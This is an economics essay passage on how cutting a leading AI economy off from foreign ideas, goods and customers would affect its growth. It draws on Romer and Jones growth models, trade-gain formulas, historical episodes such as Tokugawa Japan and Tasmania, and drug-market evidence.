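The left side can stay constant only if the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at rate *n*, the top grows at *λn*. If ideas grow at rate *g*, the bottom grows at (1 − *φ*)*g*. Setting the two equal gives

*g* = *λn*/(1 − *φ*).

The growth rate of ideas depends on how fast the number of researchers grows, not on how many there are. If *λ* is 1, *φ* is −1 and the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year, ideas grow 2 percent a year whether the economy starts with a thousand researchers or a million.

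The number of researchers instead determines how many ideas the economy has at any time. Rearranging the equation gives

*A* = (*δR*^*λ*/*g*)^(1/(1 − *φ*)),

so the stock of ideas is proportional to *R*^(*λ*/(1 − *φ*)). In the example the exponent is 0.5, and an economy with four times as many researchers has twice as many ideas. If income per person is proportional to the stock of ideas and a fixed share of people do research, population size sets the level of income and population growth sets how fast income grows.

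Jones (1998), in *Growth*, explained that policies that persuade a larger share of the population to do research raise income, but they raise growth only for a while before it returns to its old rate. If the number of researchers stops rising, growth fades. In the example, it would fall from 2 percent to 1 percent after 25 years and to 0.5 percent after 75. Some of the growth in rich countries may therefore have been temporary. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, noted that the share of American workers in research tripled between 1950 and 1993 while growth stayed stable. That share can't keep tripling, and Jones concluded that the American economy was far from its long-run path.

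Other economists tried to remove the effect of size on growth without making growth depend on population. Young (1995; a different economist from the Young who wrote about markets in 1928) pointed out in *Growth Without Scale Effects* that a larger economy also has more kinds of products. A new type of contraceptive gives people more choice, but improving it takes research of its own. A country with 1,000 researchers and 100 products has 10 researchers per product. A country twice as large may have 2,000 researchers and 200 products, which is still 10 per product, so its products improve no faster. People in the larger country are still better off because they have more products to choose from.

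If Young was right, an isolated leader would keep its growth rate as long as it made fewer kinds of products, though losing that variety would be similar to losing specialized inputs. Jones objected that this result holds only if the number of products grows exactly in proportion to the population. If it grows more slowly, each product gets more researchers over time and growth speeds up, as in Romer's model. If it grows faster, improvement within each product slows toward zero and growth again depends on population growth. Even when the number of products does grow in proportion to the population, Young's result still requires *φ* to equal 1 in the equation for each product's improvement.

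### How quickly research gets harder

Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, tested whether research becomes less productive. They measured research effort as research spending divided by a skilled worker's wage, and research productivity as the growth rate divided by that effort. From the early 1970s on, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. By the 2010s, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen to less than one eighteenth of its initial level. For the whole American economy, they found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while growth had slowed, and that research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

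Young could explain the national figures by saying that the extra researchers had spread out over more products. The chip figures are harder for him to explain because they show a steep decline in research productivity for a single kind of product. Bloom and colleagues also found declines for several crops and in medical research.

The speed of the decline gives a rough value for *φ*. Under Jones's equation with *λ* = 1, research productivity falls 1 − *φ* times as fast as the stock of ideas grows. If research productivity fell 5.1 percent a year while overall productivity grew 1.7 percent, 1 − *φ* is about 3 and *φ* is about −2. The stock of ideas is then proportional to the cube root of the number of researchers. A leader that could draw on only a quarter as many researchers as before would end up with 37 percent less knowledge than it otherwise would have.

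Kremer had earlier obtained very different values, *λ* = 1.2 and *φ* = 0.4, by combining a growth model of the distant past with postwar figures, in which population grew 1 percent a year and technology 2 percent. With these values, the stock of ideas would be proportional to the square of the number of researchers, and the same leader would end up with one sixteenth as much knowledge. The difference arises partly because Kremer counted people, while Bloom and colleagues counted research effort, which has grown much faster than population. Attributing 2 percent growth in knowledge to a 1 percent rise in population makes additional people look far more valuable than attributing similar growth to a 5 percent increase in research.

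Critics have questioned whether productivity statistics measure ideas at all, since the statistics rise and fall with education, regulation, business cycles and the movement of workers between industries. Fort, Goldschlag, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, matched American firms to their patents over 46 years and found that patents per researcher had increased. Firms' patents were about as closely linked to their growth as before, but the part of growth unrelated to patenting had declined. Patents vary in how much invention they represent, and firms may have patented more readily, although the study found little sign of a general fall in high-quality patents. Its findings fit the chip figures if invention has become harder in some fields while growth elsewhere has slowed for reasons unrelated to research.

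If the critics are right, the decline in measured research productivity overstates how quickly ideas get harder to find, *φ* is higher than −2, and the loss from doing without the world's researchers is more than 37 percent. Statistical tests comparing Young's kind of model with Jones's have also had mixed results. In some, Young's predicts later productivity growth better, while others strongly support Jones's. Neither kind of test gives much support to Romer's original equation, in which the number of researchers determines growth.

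### Trade in goods and the flow of ideas

All these models treat isolation as the loss of everything foreign at once. Romer cited the economic historian Kenneth Sokoloff, who had found that people in American counties took out many more patents after a canal or a newly dredged river reached them in the early nineteenth century. A canal brings customers and machines as well as news of other people's inventions, so Sokoloff's finding doesn't show which of these mattered. *Economic Integration and Endogenous Growth*, by Luis Rivera-Batiz and Paul Romer (1991), separates trade in goods from the exchange of ideas. It models two identical countries that begin to exchange goods, ideas or both, and the effect on growth depends on what researchers work with.

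In one version of their model, research follows Romer's equation and needs only skilled people and existing knowledge. If the two countries trade machines but their researchers can't read each other's work, both countries get a one-time rise in income, but their long-run growth rate doesn't change. Each design sells in a market twice as large, so research pays twice as well. But factories also have twice as many kinds of machines, so skilled people there produce twice as much too and have no reason to switch to research. If researchers can also draw on each other's designs, each researcher becomes twice as productive and growth rises permanently.

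In the other version, the lab equipment model, research needs the same mix of skilled people, ordinary workers and machines as factory production does. Knowledge helps researchers only through the machines it makes possible. Trading machines raises growth in this model because an inventor can sell to both countries while the cost of inventing stays the same. Letting researchers in the two countries read each other's work does not raise growth further.

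The same reasoning applies in reverse to a country that has been fully connected and then loses a link. Suppose two equal blocs grow 2 percent a year together, and use the values of *a* and *b* from the earlier example of Romer's model, with matching assumptions about savers and factories for the lab equipment version. The long-run growth rates are then:

| What each bloc keeps | Research needs knowledge | Research needs equipment |
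|---|---|---|
| Foreign goods and foreign ideas | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Foreign goods only | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| Foreign ideas only | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Neither | 0.4% | 0.5% |

In the version where research needs knowledge, a bloc that loses foreign goods but keeps foreign ideas still produces less. Output in Romer's model is proportional to the number of kinds of machines, so a bloc that can no longer buy half of them eventually produces half as much as it would have, though it grows just as fast. The loss would be smaller if the bloc could build the foreign machines itself. Its engineers could learn how from the patents, and a government at odds with the other bloc might ignore the patent holders' rights.

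An AI leader could lose access to foreign goods without losing access to foreign ideas, or the reverse. If it banned imports, its researchers could still read foreign papers and patents. If foreign laboratories stopped publishing but foreign factories kept selling, it could buy the machines but not read about the methods behind them. Goods and ideas are hard to separate completely, since engineers learn a lot by taking a machine apart, and some knowledge is in neither the machine nor the patent. A firm that made chip-printing machines could publish every drawing and still leave out what its technicians have learned about keeping them running.

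The growth losses also depend on how much the two blocs' researchers had duplicated each other's work. Jones noted that Romer's school expected integration to speed up growth only if the countries' researchers worked on different things. If both blocs had been inventing the same products, each would lose less from a split, because its own researchers would already have most of the ideas.

Real research needs both knowledge and equipment. Mathematicians can do a lot with foreign papers alone, but a drug company needs the microscopes and chemical reagents that foreign firms sell. The more a field relies on experiments, the more a ban on imports would slow its research. Like Romer's model, both versions of the Rivera-Batiz and Romer model assume that growth can go on forever with a fixed number of people. If research gets harder, as Jones argued, the growth losses in the table would be temporary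 but would still leave income lower.

### The cost of isolation in Romer's and Jones's models

People who claim that a leader needs the world's scale to keep inventing usually don't state which research equation they assume. Suppose a leader with a quarter of the world's researchers loses all new foreign ideas, in a world where income per person had been growing 2 percent a year. Under Romer's equation, with a fixed share of people in research, its growth falls to 0.5 percent and stays there. Under Jones's equation, with *λ* = 1, *φ* = −1 and research effort still growing 4 percent a year, growth also falls to 0.5 percent at first, because three quarters of the new ideas stop arriving. It then recovers as the leader's research effort grows, because fewer ideas have been found than on the old path, which makes new ones easier to find. Growth is back to 1 percent after about 27 years and to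 1.8 percent after about 82.

The leader's income per person would fall short of what it would have been with the flow of ideas intact by these amounts:

| Years after the break | Shortfall under Romer's equation | Shortfall under Jones's equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 13% |
| 30 | 36% | 31% |
| 100 | 78% | 49% |
| 200 | 95% | 50% |

The two equations' results differ by only one percentage point after ten years, so the choice between Romer and Jones doesn't affect the claim that isolation would badly hurt a leader's research within a decade. The choice does matter for whether the leader would fall ever further behind, and the postwar record supports Jones more than Romer.

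The difference also affects whether the leader could keep up with everyone else. If the other countries kept sharing ideas among themselves, they would have three quarters of the researchers. Under Romer's equation they would grow 1.5 percent a year and the leader 0.5 percent, so the gap would widen indefinitely. Under Jones's equation both would return to 2 percent growth, and the leader's income per person would settle at about 58 percent of the others'.

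The two equations also differ on whether extra researchers would fully restore the leader's income. If after ten years the leader had enough AI researchers to match the research effort it used to share with the whole world, and kept pace with that effort's growth, then under Jones's equation its income would gradually return to the old path. Under Romer's, its income would grow 2 percent a year again but remain 14 percent below that path unless the leader added still more researchers.

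## What economies lost when they were cut off from others

The shortfalls in the last section came from models, and different models gave different answers. Economists have also used the historical record, estimating what countries gain from imports and studying the few episodes in which a country abruptly stopped or started trading. Other researchers have looked at what happened to islanders, and to scientists in wartime, when they stopped hearing about other people's inventions.

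### What buying abroad is worth

Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2012), in *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?*, showed that in a large class of trade models the loss from autarky depends on only two numbers. The first is the home share, *h*, the fraction of a country's spending that goes to domestic goods. The second is the trade elasticity, *e*, roughly the percentage by which imports fall relative to domestic purchases when foreign goods become 1 percent dearer. A country that stopped trading would lose this fraction of its real income:

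1 − *h*^(1/*e*).

If a country spends 90 percent of its money at home and *e* is 5, it would lose about 2 percent, since 0.9 to the power 0.2 is 0.979.

The reasoning is simplest in a model where each country makes one distinct good. Let *P* be the cost of a given standard of living when people can buy from everyone, and *P*ₕ the cost when they can buy only domestic goods. The home share is then *h* = (*P*ₕ/*P*)^(−*e*). With *e* = 5, a home share of 0.9 means that living on domestic goods alone would cost 2.1 percent more. People spend little on imports when imports save them little, so their spending on imports indicates how much they would lose without them.

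The same formula holds in models that explain trade differently, for example by the growth of the most productive firms or by the greater variety of goods. Once the models fit the same import data, they all give the same loss. Arkolakis and colleagues concluded that a decade of data on individual firms had so far not changed the estimated gains from trade much.

In the United States, imports were 7 percent of total spending in 2000. With elasticities between 5 and 10, the formula gives a loss of 0.7 to 1.4 percent. The earlier formula for specialized inputs is closely related but gave much larger losses. In the simplest trade model *e* equals *s* − 1, so an economy that spent only a quarter of its money at home would lose 24 percent, the figure in the earlier table for *s* = 6. Trade barriers, which the table left out, lead Americans to spend far more than a quarter of their money at home.

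The estimates rise steeply when the calculation allows for different kinds of goods. In *Trade Theory with Numbers*, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare (2013) computed the loss for 33 countries from 2008 data, first with one kind of good and then with 35 sectors. They next added imported inputs, and finally economies of scale and firms that differ in productivity.

| Country | One kind of good | 35 sectors | With traded inputs | With economies of scale as well |
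|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| Japan | 1.7% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 32.7% |
| China | 2.6% | 4.0% | 11.5% | 77.9% |
| Germany | 4.5% | 12.7% | 21.3% | 52.9% |
| Denmark | 5.8% | 30.2% | 41.4% | 44.8% |
| Average | 4.4% | 15.3% | 26.9% | 40.0% |

A country's average home share can hide its dependence on imports in one sector. Suppose a country spends half its money on food and half on machinery, and buys 99 percent of its food and 61 percent of its machinery at home. Its overall home share is 80 percent, and the simple formula with an elasticity of 5 gives a loss of 4.4 percent. But if the elasticity is 8 for food and only 1 for machinery, the loss is 1 − 0.99^(0.5/8) × 0.61^(0.5/1), or 22 percent, almost all of it from machinery.

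This version assumes that people keep spending the same fraction of their income on each sector, however expensive it becomes. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare noted that the loss is then infinite if a country can't make some good at all. The assumption exaggerates the loss for a good like bananas, but it may not exaggerate it much for advanced chips, which nearly every other industry uses.

Losses are larger when countries also trade inputs. Without foreign steel, domestic machines cost more, which raises the cost of the domestic steel they are used to make. In the one-good model, the exponent 1/*e* becomes 1/(*e*(1 − *a*)), where *a* is the share of production costs spent on bought-in inputs. If *a* is one half, the loss for a home share of 0.9 rises from 2.1 to 4.1 percent.

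The last column needs more caution. In those models, cheaper inputs also make it cheaper to start new firms, which supply still more inputs, and this feedback can grow without limit. With the actual input shares in their data, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare found that the loss would not be finite for any country, so they used a simplified set of shares instead. China's 78 percent loss comes more from this feedback than from anything special about Chinese trade. For a large, rich country such as the United States, the versions of the model agree more closely and give a lasting loss of roughly 2 to 10 percent.

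A large country can also shift part of the loss from restricting trade onto its partners. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare calculated the effect of a 40 percent American tariff on all imports, with no retaliation. American real income would rise by 0.2 to 0.4 percent, because foreign sellers would accept lower prices, while Canada's would fall by 1.0 to 2.2 percent. If every country imposed the tariff, the United States would lose 0.4 to 1.2 percent and the average country would lose 1.4 to 3.5 percent. A leader that cared mainly about its share of world output might accept a small loss to impose larger ones on others. Autarky, however, would cut off even the most valuable imports, which a tariff still lets through.

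### Three interruptions of trade

Hardly any market economy has chosen autarky in modern times, and most countries that came close had planned economies or were at war. Nineteenth-century Japan is an exception. Its Tokugawa rulers closed the country in 1635 and let only Chinese and Dutch merchants trade, in small amounts, from compounds in Nagasaki. American warships arrived in 1853, and Western powers forced Japan to sign treaties that opened its ports in July 1859 and capped tariffs at 5 percent. Until then, about 30 million people had lived in a busy market economy that bought almost nothing from abroad.

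Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, used prices from Japan's last closed years to value the goods it later traded. Suppose that in a closed economy a bolt of cloth cost 3 coins and a bale of silk cost 2. If the country later swaps 10 bales of silk for 10 bolts of cloth, it gives up goods worth 20 coins at the old prices and receives goods worth 30, so it gains at most 10 coins from trade. This is an upper limit because silk becomes more expensive to produce as weavers and farmers move into it.

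On this measure, trade was worth about 0.22 gold ryō (the Japanese coin of the time) per person, when income per person was between 2.4 and 4.1 ryō. Bernhofen and Brown concluded that the gain was at most 8 or 9 percent of output. An earlier estimate was as high as 65 percent, mainly because some prices had changed so much. In a later summary, Bernhofen and Brown gave about 7 percent and noted that this is more than newer trade models would predict. Japan's imports were almost 4 percent of its output by the mid-1870s, which implies a home share of about 0.96, and with an elasticity of 5 those models give a loss of only 0.8 percent.

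Much of the gap probably comes from what Japan was importing. Nearly two thirds of the measured gain came from woollen cloth and muskets, neither of which Japan could replace. The Japanese kept no sheep, and their weapons had hardly improved in the two centuries since they had learned gun-making from the Portuguese. For the formula to give a 7 percent loss, the trade elasticity would have to be about 0.6 instead of 5, which means domestic goods were very poor substitutes for imports.

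The 7 or 8 percent leaves out what Japan later gained from foreign knowledge. Bernhofen and Brown chose the years before 1876 because Western machinery had barely arrived. Under the closed regime, income per person grew an estimated 0.15 to 0.4 percent a year. Later in the century, after Japan had imported a great deal of technology and equipment, it grew about 1.5 percent a year. Thirty years of growth at 1.5 percent instead of 0.4 leaves income per person 39 percent higher, several times the gain from trading silk for cloth. Foreign technology doesn't explain the whole difference, since a new government took power in 1868 and abolished the feudal domains, built schools and reformed taxes. But the comparison fits the models in the last section, in which the loss from missing foreign ideas starts small and grows.

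The United States chose something close to autarky in December 1807, when President Thomas Jefferson banned American ships from sailing to foreign ports, hoping to make Britain and France stop seizing them. The ban lasted until March 1809. Exports such as cotton piled up and became cheap at home, while imports became scarce and expensive. Using monthly prices, the economic historian Douglas Irwin estimated the cost at about 5 percent of national income, at a time when exports and shipping earnings came to about 13 percent of it. The cost was smaller than the trade share because some trade continued and because Americans began to make or do without part of what they had imported. A home share of 0.87 and an elasticity of 5 would give 2.7 percent, so the formula again underestimates the loss, though by less than for Japan. The formula assumes that a country has finished adjusting, but fifteen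 months is too short to build many new industries.

Napoleon's blockade of Britain, which began in 1806, lasted longer and had a better result for one French industry. French manufacturers knew how cotton-spinning machines worked but had struggled to compete with Britain, which made machine-spun yarn far more cheaply. The blockade didn't stop all British goods, but it pushed smugglers away from the North Sea and towards southern Europe, so northern France got much more protection from British yarn than southern France did. The economist Réka Juhász compared the two and found that the better-protected regions built more mechanized spinning capacity. They kept it after the peace, and their industry produced more per person until some time in the second half of the nineteenth century.

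Juhász compared French regions, so her results don't establish that the blockade made France as a whole richer, and during it French weavers and shoppers paid more for yarn. The case does show that a closed economy can sometimes learn to make what it used to import, and that a guaranteed home market can help it start. But conditions in France were favourable. The French already had designs for the machines, and a spinning mill needed only carpenters, metalworkers and water power, which they also had. A country that lost access to ASML's chip-printing machines would have a much harder time replacing them.

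### Where the gains from specialization seem to stop

On most estimates, a country the size of the United States would lose less than a tenth of its income by closing its borders, even though Adam Smith's pin-makers multiplied their output many times over by dividing their work. Phil Trammell, an economist at Stanford University, said in a 2025 interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, that economists tend to think the benefits of specialization keep growing up to the size of a small city or a small country. Beyond that size, on this view, doubling an economy simply doubles its output. One reason is that similar countries seem to gain little from trading with each other. Trammell put the gain from trade between the United States and Canada at perhaps a few percent of output. Cutting such a link suddenly could reduce output by much more for a while, because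 firms would have to reorganise their supply chains.

Trammell found the levelling-off suspicious because it would be odd if, out of all the ways to arrange matter and energy, the gains from specialization stopped at exactly the size that small cities or small countries happen to have reached by 2025. His explanation is that people have not yet worked out how to use the scale they have. Medieval scholars fell into about four kinds, such as theologians and lawyers. If their number had suddenly risen a hundredfold, most of the newcomers would have duplicated each other's work until somebody invented fields such as molecular biology. Populations and cities grew faster in the last century than people could think of new specialties, and Trammell believes that this has left much possible specialization unused.

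He called this a pet theory and offered no measurements for it. If he is right, trade data can't show the full value of a large market, because they record only the specialties that exist today. An AI leader could at first add specialties that its own market was already large enough to support. AI systems might work out in months which new occupations and components were worth having, and a country of 300 million people could grow richer this way without foreign customers. As it ran out of these specialties, the size of its market would start to limit it, and the rest of the world would be worth more to it than today's estimates imply.

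The American figures also make the levelling-off look clearer than it is. Denmark has about 6 million people, and three of the four calculations by Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare put its loss at 30 percent or more. Losses that large would mean the gains continue well past the size of a small country. The single-good formula puts Denmark's loss at 6 percent, which fits better with the view Trammell described.

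### Peoples whom the sea cut off

Evidence on the loss of ideas goes back to the end of the last ice age, when melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between some parts of the world. For thousands of years afterwards, people in Eurasia-Africa, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and the small nearby Flinders Island had little or no contact with one another. Kremer used this separation to test his theory that larger populations invent more. The groups had presumably started with similar tools, so if he was right, the places with more people should have pulled ahead.

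In Kremer's model, better technology lets the same land support more people, so population density can stand in for technology. By about 1500, as Europeans began to reconnect these regions, Eurasia and Africa had around 5 people per square kilometre, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. This is the order Kremer's theory predicts. On Flinders Island, the smallest of the five regions, the whole population had died out.

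Tasmania fits less neatly, because its population density was not clearly lower than Australia's. Diamond (1993), in *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, put Tasmania's population when Europeans arrived at about 5,000, on an island the size of Ireland, and Australia's at between 300,000 and 1 million. Tasmania therefore had about 0.07 people per square kilometre and Australia between 0.04 and 0.13, though much of Australia is desert. Five regions are also very few for a statistical test, and they differed in more than population. Eurasia, for instance, had most of the plants and animals that people have managed to domesticate.

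Kremer's longer series, which relates world population growth to world population over a million years, has more observations, but they are less reliable. Trammell called the data "really sketchy". He also doubted that we can learn from the distant past how hard ideas are to find now. Growth in Kremer's series means more copies of the human body, whereas modern growth mostly means new and better kinds of goods. On this view, Kremer's figures measure a different quantity from those of Bloom and colleagues in the last section.

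Tools offer a more direct comparison than population density. The Tasmanians had about two dozen kinds of object. They lacked many things that Australians across the strait used, including boomerangs, spear-throwers, axes with handles, fish hooks and sewing needles. Diamond considered three explanations for these gaps. First, some things, such as dogs, reached Australia from abroad after the strait had flooded. Second, others, perhaps including a type of small, fine stone blade, may have been invented in Australia and never crossed the strait. Third, the Tasmanians gave up some things they once had. They made bone needles and awls 7,000 years ago but had stopped by 3,500 years ago. They had also caught fish, which supplied about a tenth of their food energy, but by the time Europeans arrived they refused to eat it.

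Archaeologists disagree about why the Tasmanians stopped fishing. Some have argued that fishing was a poor use of time once the Tasmanians could hunt seals and seabirds, which have more fat. Diamond was not persuaded, because the Tasmanians kept eating shellfish, which have little fat, and Australians in a similar climate kept fishing. Tasmanian technology was not declining in general, either. About 4,000 years ago the Tasmanians began to visit islands several miles offshore, probably on a new kind of raft.

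Diamond thought that any society may drop a useful practice through fashion, taboo or the interests of a powerful group. A society with neighbours who still use the practice either takes it up again or loses out to them. Some Pacific islanders killed all their pigs and later bought new ones from other islands. The samurai of closed Japan largely abandoned guns, which let commoners fight them on equal terms, and no neighbour was close enough to make this dangerous until foreign warships arrived. The Tasmanians had nobody to relearn fishing from. An economy that kept its skills in stored AI models would be less likely to forget them, because the models would keep them without practice. But its government could still ban or neglect a useful technology, and without foreign rivals it might take longer to notice the mistake.

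*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, by the anthropologists Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, compares the fishing and shellfishing tools of ten island societies at about the time of first European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds of tool. Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71, or about five and a half times as many for a population 250 times as large. Islands with more people also had more complicated tools.

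Other tests have given mixed results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that among 40 farming and herding peoples, larger groups had more tools and more complex ones. Among hunter-gatherers, according to *Expanding the causal menu*, the risk of going hungry has predicted the complexity of tools better than population density has, and a survey of the field found that more than two thirds of all tests failed to support the population theory. Kline and Boyd argued that the earlier tests failed because they used peoples on continents, who learn from their neighbours, so the size of one group is a bad measure of how many people's ideas reach it. That number is easier to estimate on islands, but ten islands is a small sample.

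The theory behind the tests has also drawn criticism. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) replaced the definition of complexity in models linking population to technology with one from the social scientist Herbert Simon, and found that population mattered much less. In 2016 Krist Vaesen and three other researchers argued that the standard models produce a population effect only under implausible conditions, and that archaeological and ethnographic evidence conflicts with such an effect. They included Tasmania among the cases that population size does not explain.

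The critics mostly dispute the effect of a group's size on the tools it can maintain, but contact between groups may have a separate effect. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* models populations that invent things separately and then mix, combining their ideas into inventions that neither group would have made alone. A leading economy that cut itself off would lose these combinations too, and the loss would be larger the more differently foreigners had been thinking.

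### Scientists who lost contact

Modern science provides a cleaner test, because researchers leave a written record of their work. When the First World War began in 1914, scientists on the two sides largely stopped meeting and receiving each other's journals. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues for years. Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger found in a 2018 paper that scientists began to cite recent work from abroad less often, and that the titles of papers in the separated countries became less alike.

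To find out whether this hurt research, the three compared scientists in fields where the best recent work had come from abroad with scientists in fields where it had been done at home. The war's general disruption of university life should have affected both groups about equally. The first group published less in leading journals than the second, produced less work that earned Nobel nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. Losing access to the top 1 percent of research did about twice as much harm as losing access to the top 3 percent.

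The last result suggests that an AI leader's loss would depend on who has the best ideas in each field, not on how many scientists there are in the world. If the leader's own laboratories produced nearly all the best work in a field, it would lose little there by no longer reading foreign papers. It would lose a great deal in a field where one foreign group was far ahead, even if the leader had ten times as many researchers. Because the study compares fields with one another, however, it can't show how much science as a whole lost.

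The collapse of the Soviet Union provided the opposite case. Soviet mathematicians had worked for decades with little contact with the West and become very strong in certain subjects. After 1992 many emigrated, and several hundred settled in the United States. The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran reasoned that if ideas spill over freely, Americans in those subjects should have gained most. Instead, those Americans published less than before, wrote fewer very influential papers, and more often moved to weaker universities or stopped publishing. The newcomers' work roughly made up for the decline, and Borjas and Doran saw no sign that total output in American mathematics had risen much.

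They attribute this to the limited number of university posts and journal pages, for which the newcomers competed with the Americans. The result doesn't contradict the findings on 1914, because the Americans lost posts even as they gained ideas, while wartime scientists lost access to ideas but kept their posts. It also doesn't show that foreign mathematics was worth little, since published papers may not reflect what the new methods did for physics or for later mathematicians. It does suggest that a sudden increase in researchers can produce disappointing results when the resources they need don't increase too.

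### Why small countries can be rich

Denmark's income per person was 94 percent of the American level, far higher than its small scale would suggest. A standard model that combines ideas with trade predicts only 40 percent, even after allowing for the larger gains that small countries get from trade. In a 2016 paper, Natalia Ramondo, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Milagro Saborío-Rodríguez explained much of the gap by including the cost of trading within a country. A firm in Copenhagen can reach almost every Dane in a few hours, while a firm in Maine is a long way from customers in Arizona. With these costs included, the model predicted that Denmark would have 81 percent of American income per person.

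Large countries therefore have less usable scale than their populations suggest, just as Smith's Highland nailer had fewer customers than a nailer near a port. An isolated leader could make trade cheaper within its borders and so recover some of what it lost. AI could help by handling contracts, paperwork and differences between local rules, and perhaps by driving trucks.

Openness to trade helps explain how a country as small as Denmark became rich. Alberto Alesina, Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg found that larger countries tend to do better economically when they trade little, but that size matters much less for countries that trade a lot. An open country can sell to the rest of the world, so it doesn't need a large home population. The three economists linked this to the growth in the number of countries, from 74 in 1946 to 192 in the 1990s, as trade became freer. Independence became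 more practical for small nations because it no longer cut them off from customers.

Denmark's wealth is thus poor evidence about how Denmark would do alone. Danes read foreign journals, buy foreign machines and sell medicines abroad. Comparing countries this open can't show whether access to the world's scale matters, because they all have it. The finding that size helps closed countries is more relevant to a leading AI economy in autarky.

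### Full automation and the speed of growth

In each of these cases the number of workers was nearly fixed. Japan could not add a million sheep farmers and gunsmiths in 1850, and Tasmania could not add inventors. Under full automation, a country with enough machines and materials could expand its workforce. The faster its economy then grew, the less the losses from being cut off would matter. An economy growing 2 percent a year takes more than five years to make up a 10 percent loss of output. One growing 30 percent a year, the rate in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation, takes about five months.

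A delay has the opposite effect. Suppose a country must spend five years learning to make something it used to import, and can't grow until it succeeds. At 2 percent growth, it ends up about 9 percent below its old path. At 30 percent, it ends up 73 percent below, and rivals that kept growing would be 3.7 times their earlier size. The American embargo and the French blockade hurt slow-growing economies, which gave up little growth while farmers learned to spin and mechanics copied machines.

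The trade elasticity might change as well. Economists estimate it from what people and firms buy today, which includes goods that are fairly easy to substitute, such as French and Californian wine. A fully automated economy would spend more of its income on chips, power equipment and refined metals, for which foreign suppliers may be harder to replace. With a home share of 0.9, the loss from autarky is 2 percent at an elasticity of 5, but 10 percent at an elasticity of 1 and 19 percent at 0.5. We can't tell from history which figure would apply, although the elasticity of about 0.6 for Japan's muskets and woollens suggests that the low ones are possible.

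## Who pays for invention: foreign customers or the leader's own demand

An isolated leader's inventors would also lose their foreign customers. A company will pay the fixed cost of an invention, *F*, only if *F* is less than *m* × *N*, where *m* is the profit it expects per customer and *N* is the number of customers.

Suppose a company could develop a household robot for $10 billion and then make $50 on each one it sold. With 400 million customers around the world, it would earn $20 billion and go ahead. If 300 million of them lived abroad and trade stopped, the other 100 million would bring in $5 billion, and the company would drop the project. AI engineers could make the project profitable again by cutting the development cost below $5 billion. The company could also charge more, though it would lose some customers.

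The robot might still be worth developing. Suppose each one is worth $150 more to its owner than it costs to make, but the company can capture only $50 of that. The 100 million robots sold at home would then be worth $15 billion more than they cost to make, and developing them would cost $10 billion. A government that paid for the development out of taxes would leave the country $5 billion better off.

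Foreign customers would still have made the robot cheaper for the leader. Each would pay $50 above the cost of production toward a design that the leader needs anyway, and the leader could spend that money on foreign goods. Together they would pay $15 billion above the cost of production, more than the $10 billion it cost to develop the robot. In autarky the leader's own people would bear that whole development cost.

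### What drug companies do when a market grows

The economist Jacob Schmookler titled a chapter of his 1966 book on invention "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". He showed that sales and inventions were correlated, and argued that sales mostly came first. But a good product also creates its own market, so the two would be correlated even if inventors ignored demand.

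In 2004 Acemoglu and Linn got around this problem in *Market Size in Innovation* by using changes in the ages of Americans. They worked out how much people of each age spent on each type of drug, held that pattern fixed, and calculated how changes in the population's age and income alone would have changed each market between 1970 and 2000. As the baby boomers grew older, the market for drugs that young people take shrank and the market for drugs that middle-aged people take grew, and drug companies had no influence on either change.

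When a potential market grew by 1 percent, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4 percent. For drugs with an active ingredient never before sold in the United States, the rise was 4 to 6 percent. A 1 percent rise in the potential market also went with a rise of about 4 percent in actual sales, so invention grew roughly in proportion to sales.

Their model also shows how research can stop altogether. The company with the best drug for a disease earns a profit of *π* a year until someone invents a better one. If *d* is the number of new drugs that a dollar of research yields and *r* is the interest rate, competition between companies leads to

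*n* = *dπ* − *r*

new drugs a year. Suppose *dπ* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.05. A new drug then appears about every seven years. If the company loses three quarters of its sales, *dπ* falls to 0.05 and *n* to zero, because investors would do as well by putting their money in the bank. Kremer has made a similar argument about malaria, which gets too little research because most people who catch it can't pay much for a cure. Governments can make up for missing customers. After the United States began to reward companies for developing drugs against rare diseases, death rates among people with those diseases fell relative to others.

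New drugs also arrived at about the time their markets grew, or up to five years before, even though a drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from research to approval. Acemoglu and Linn concluded that companies adjust their research to demand 10 to 20 years in advance. If so, a leader's companies would cut research years before an expected loss of foreign customers, though drugs already close to approval would probably keep arriving after it.

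Later estimates are lower. Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, used sales from 14 countries and found that 1 percent more expected revenue brought only 0.23 percent more new drugs, or one for each extra $2.5 billion. They put most earlier estimates for new drugs near 0.5. The United States makes up about 40 percent of the world market, so companies that could sell only to Americans would lose about 60 percent of their sales. The three estimates then imply:

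| Rise in new drugs for each 1% rise in sales | Fewer new drugs if 60% of sales disappear | Fewer new drugs if 75% disappear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 19% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 37% | 50% |
| 1% | 60% | 75% |

The table extrapolates from modest changes in sales to very large ones, so it is only a rough guide. If the low estimates are right, the missing drugs would also tend to be the less important ones. Dubois and colleagues suggested that companies pursue the best ideas first, and that the first drug for a disease may help patients far more than later, similar ones.

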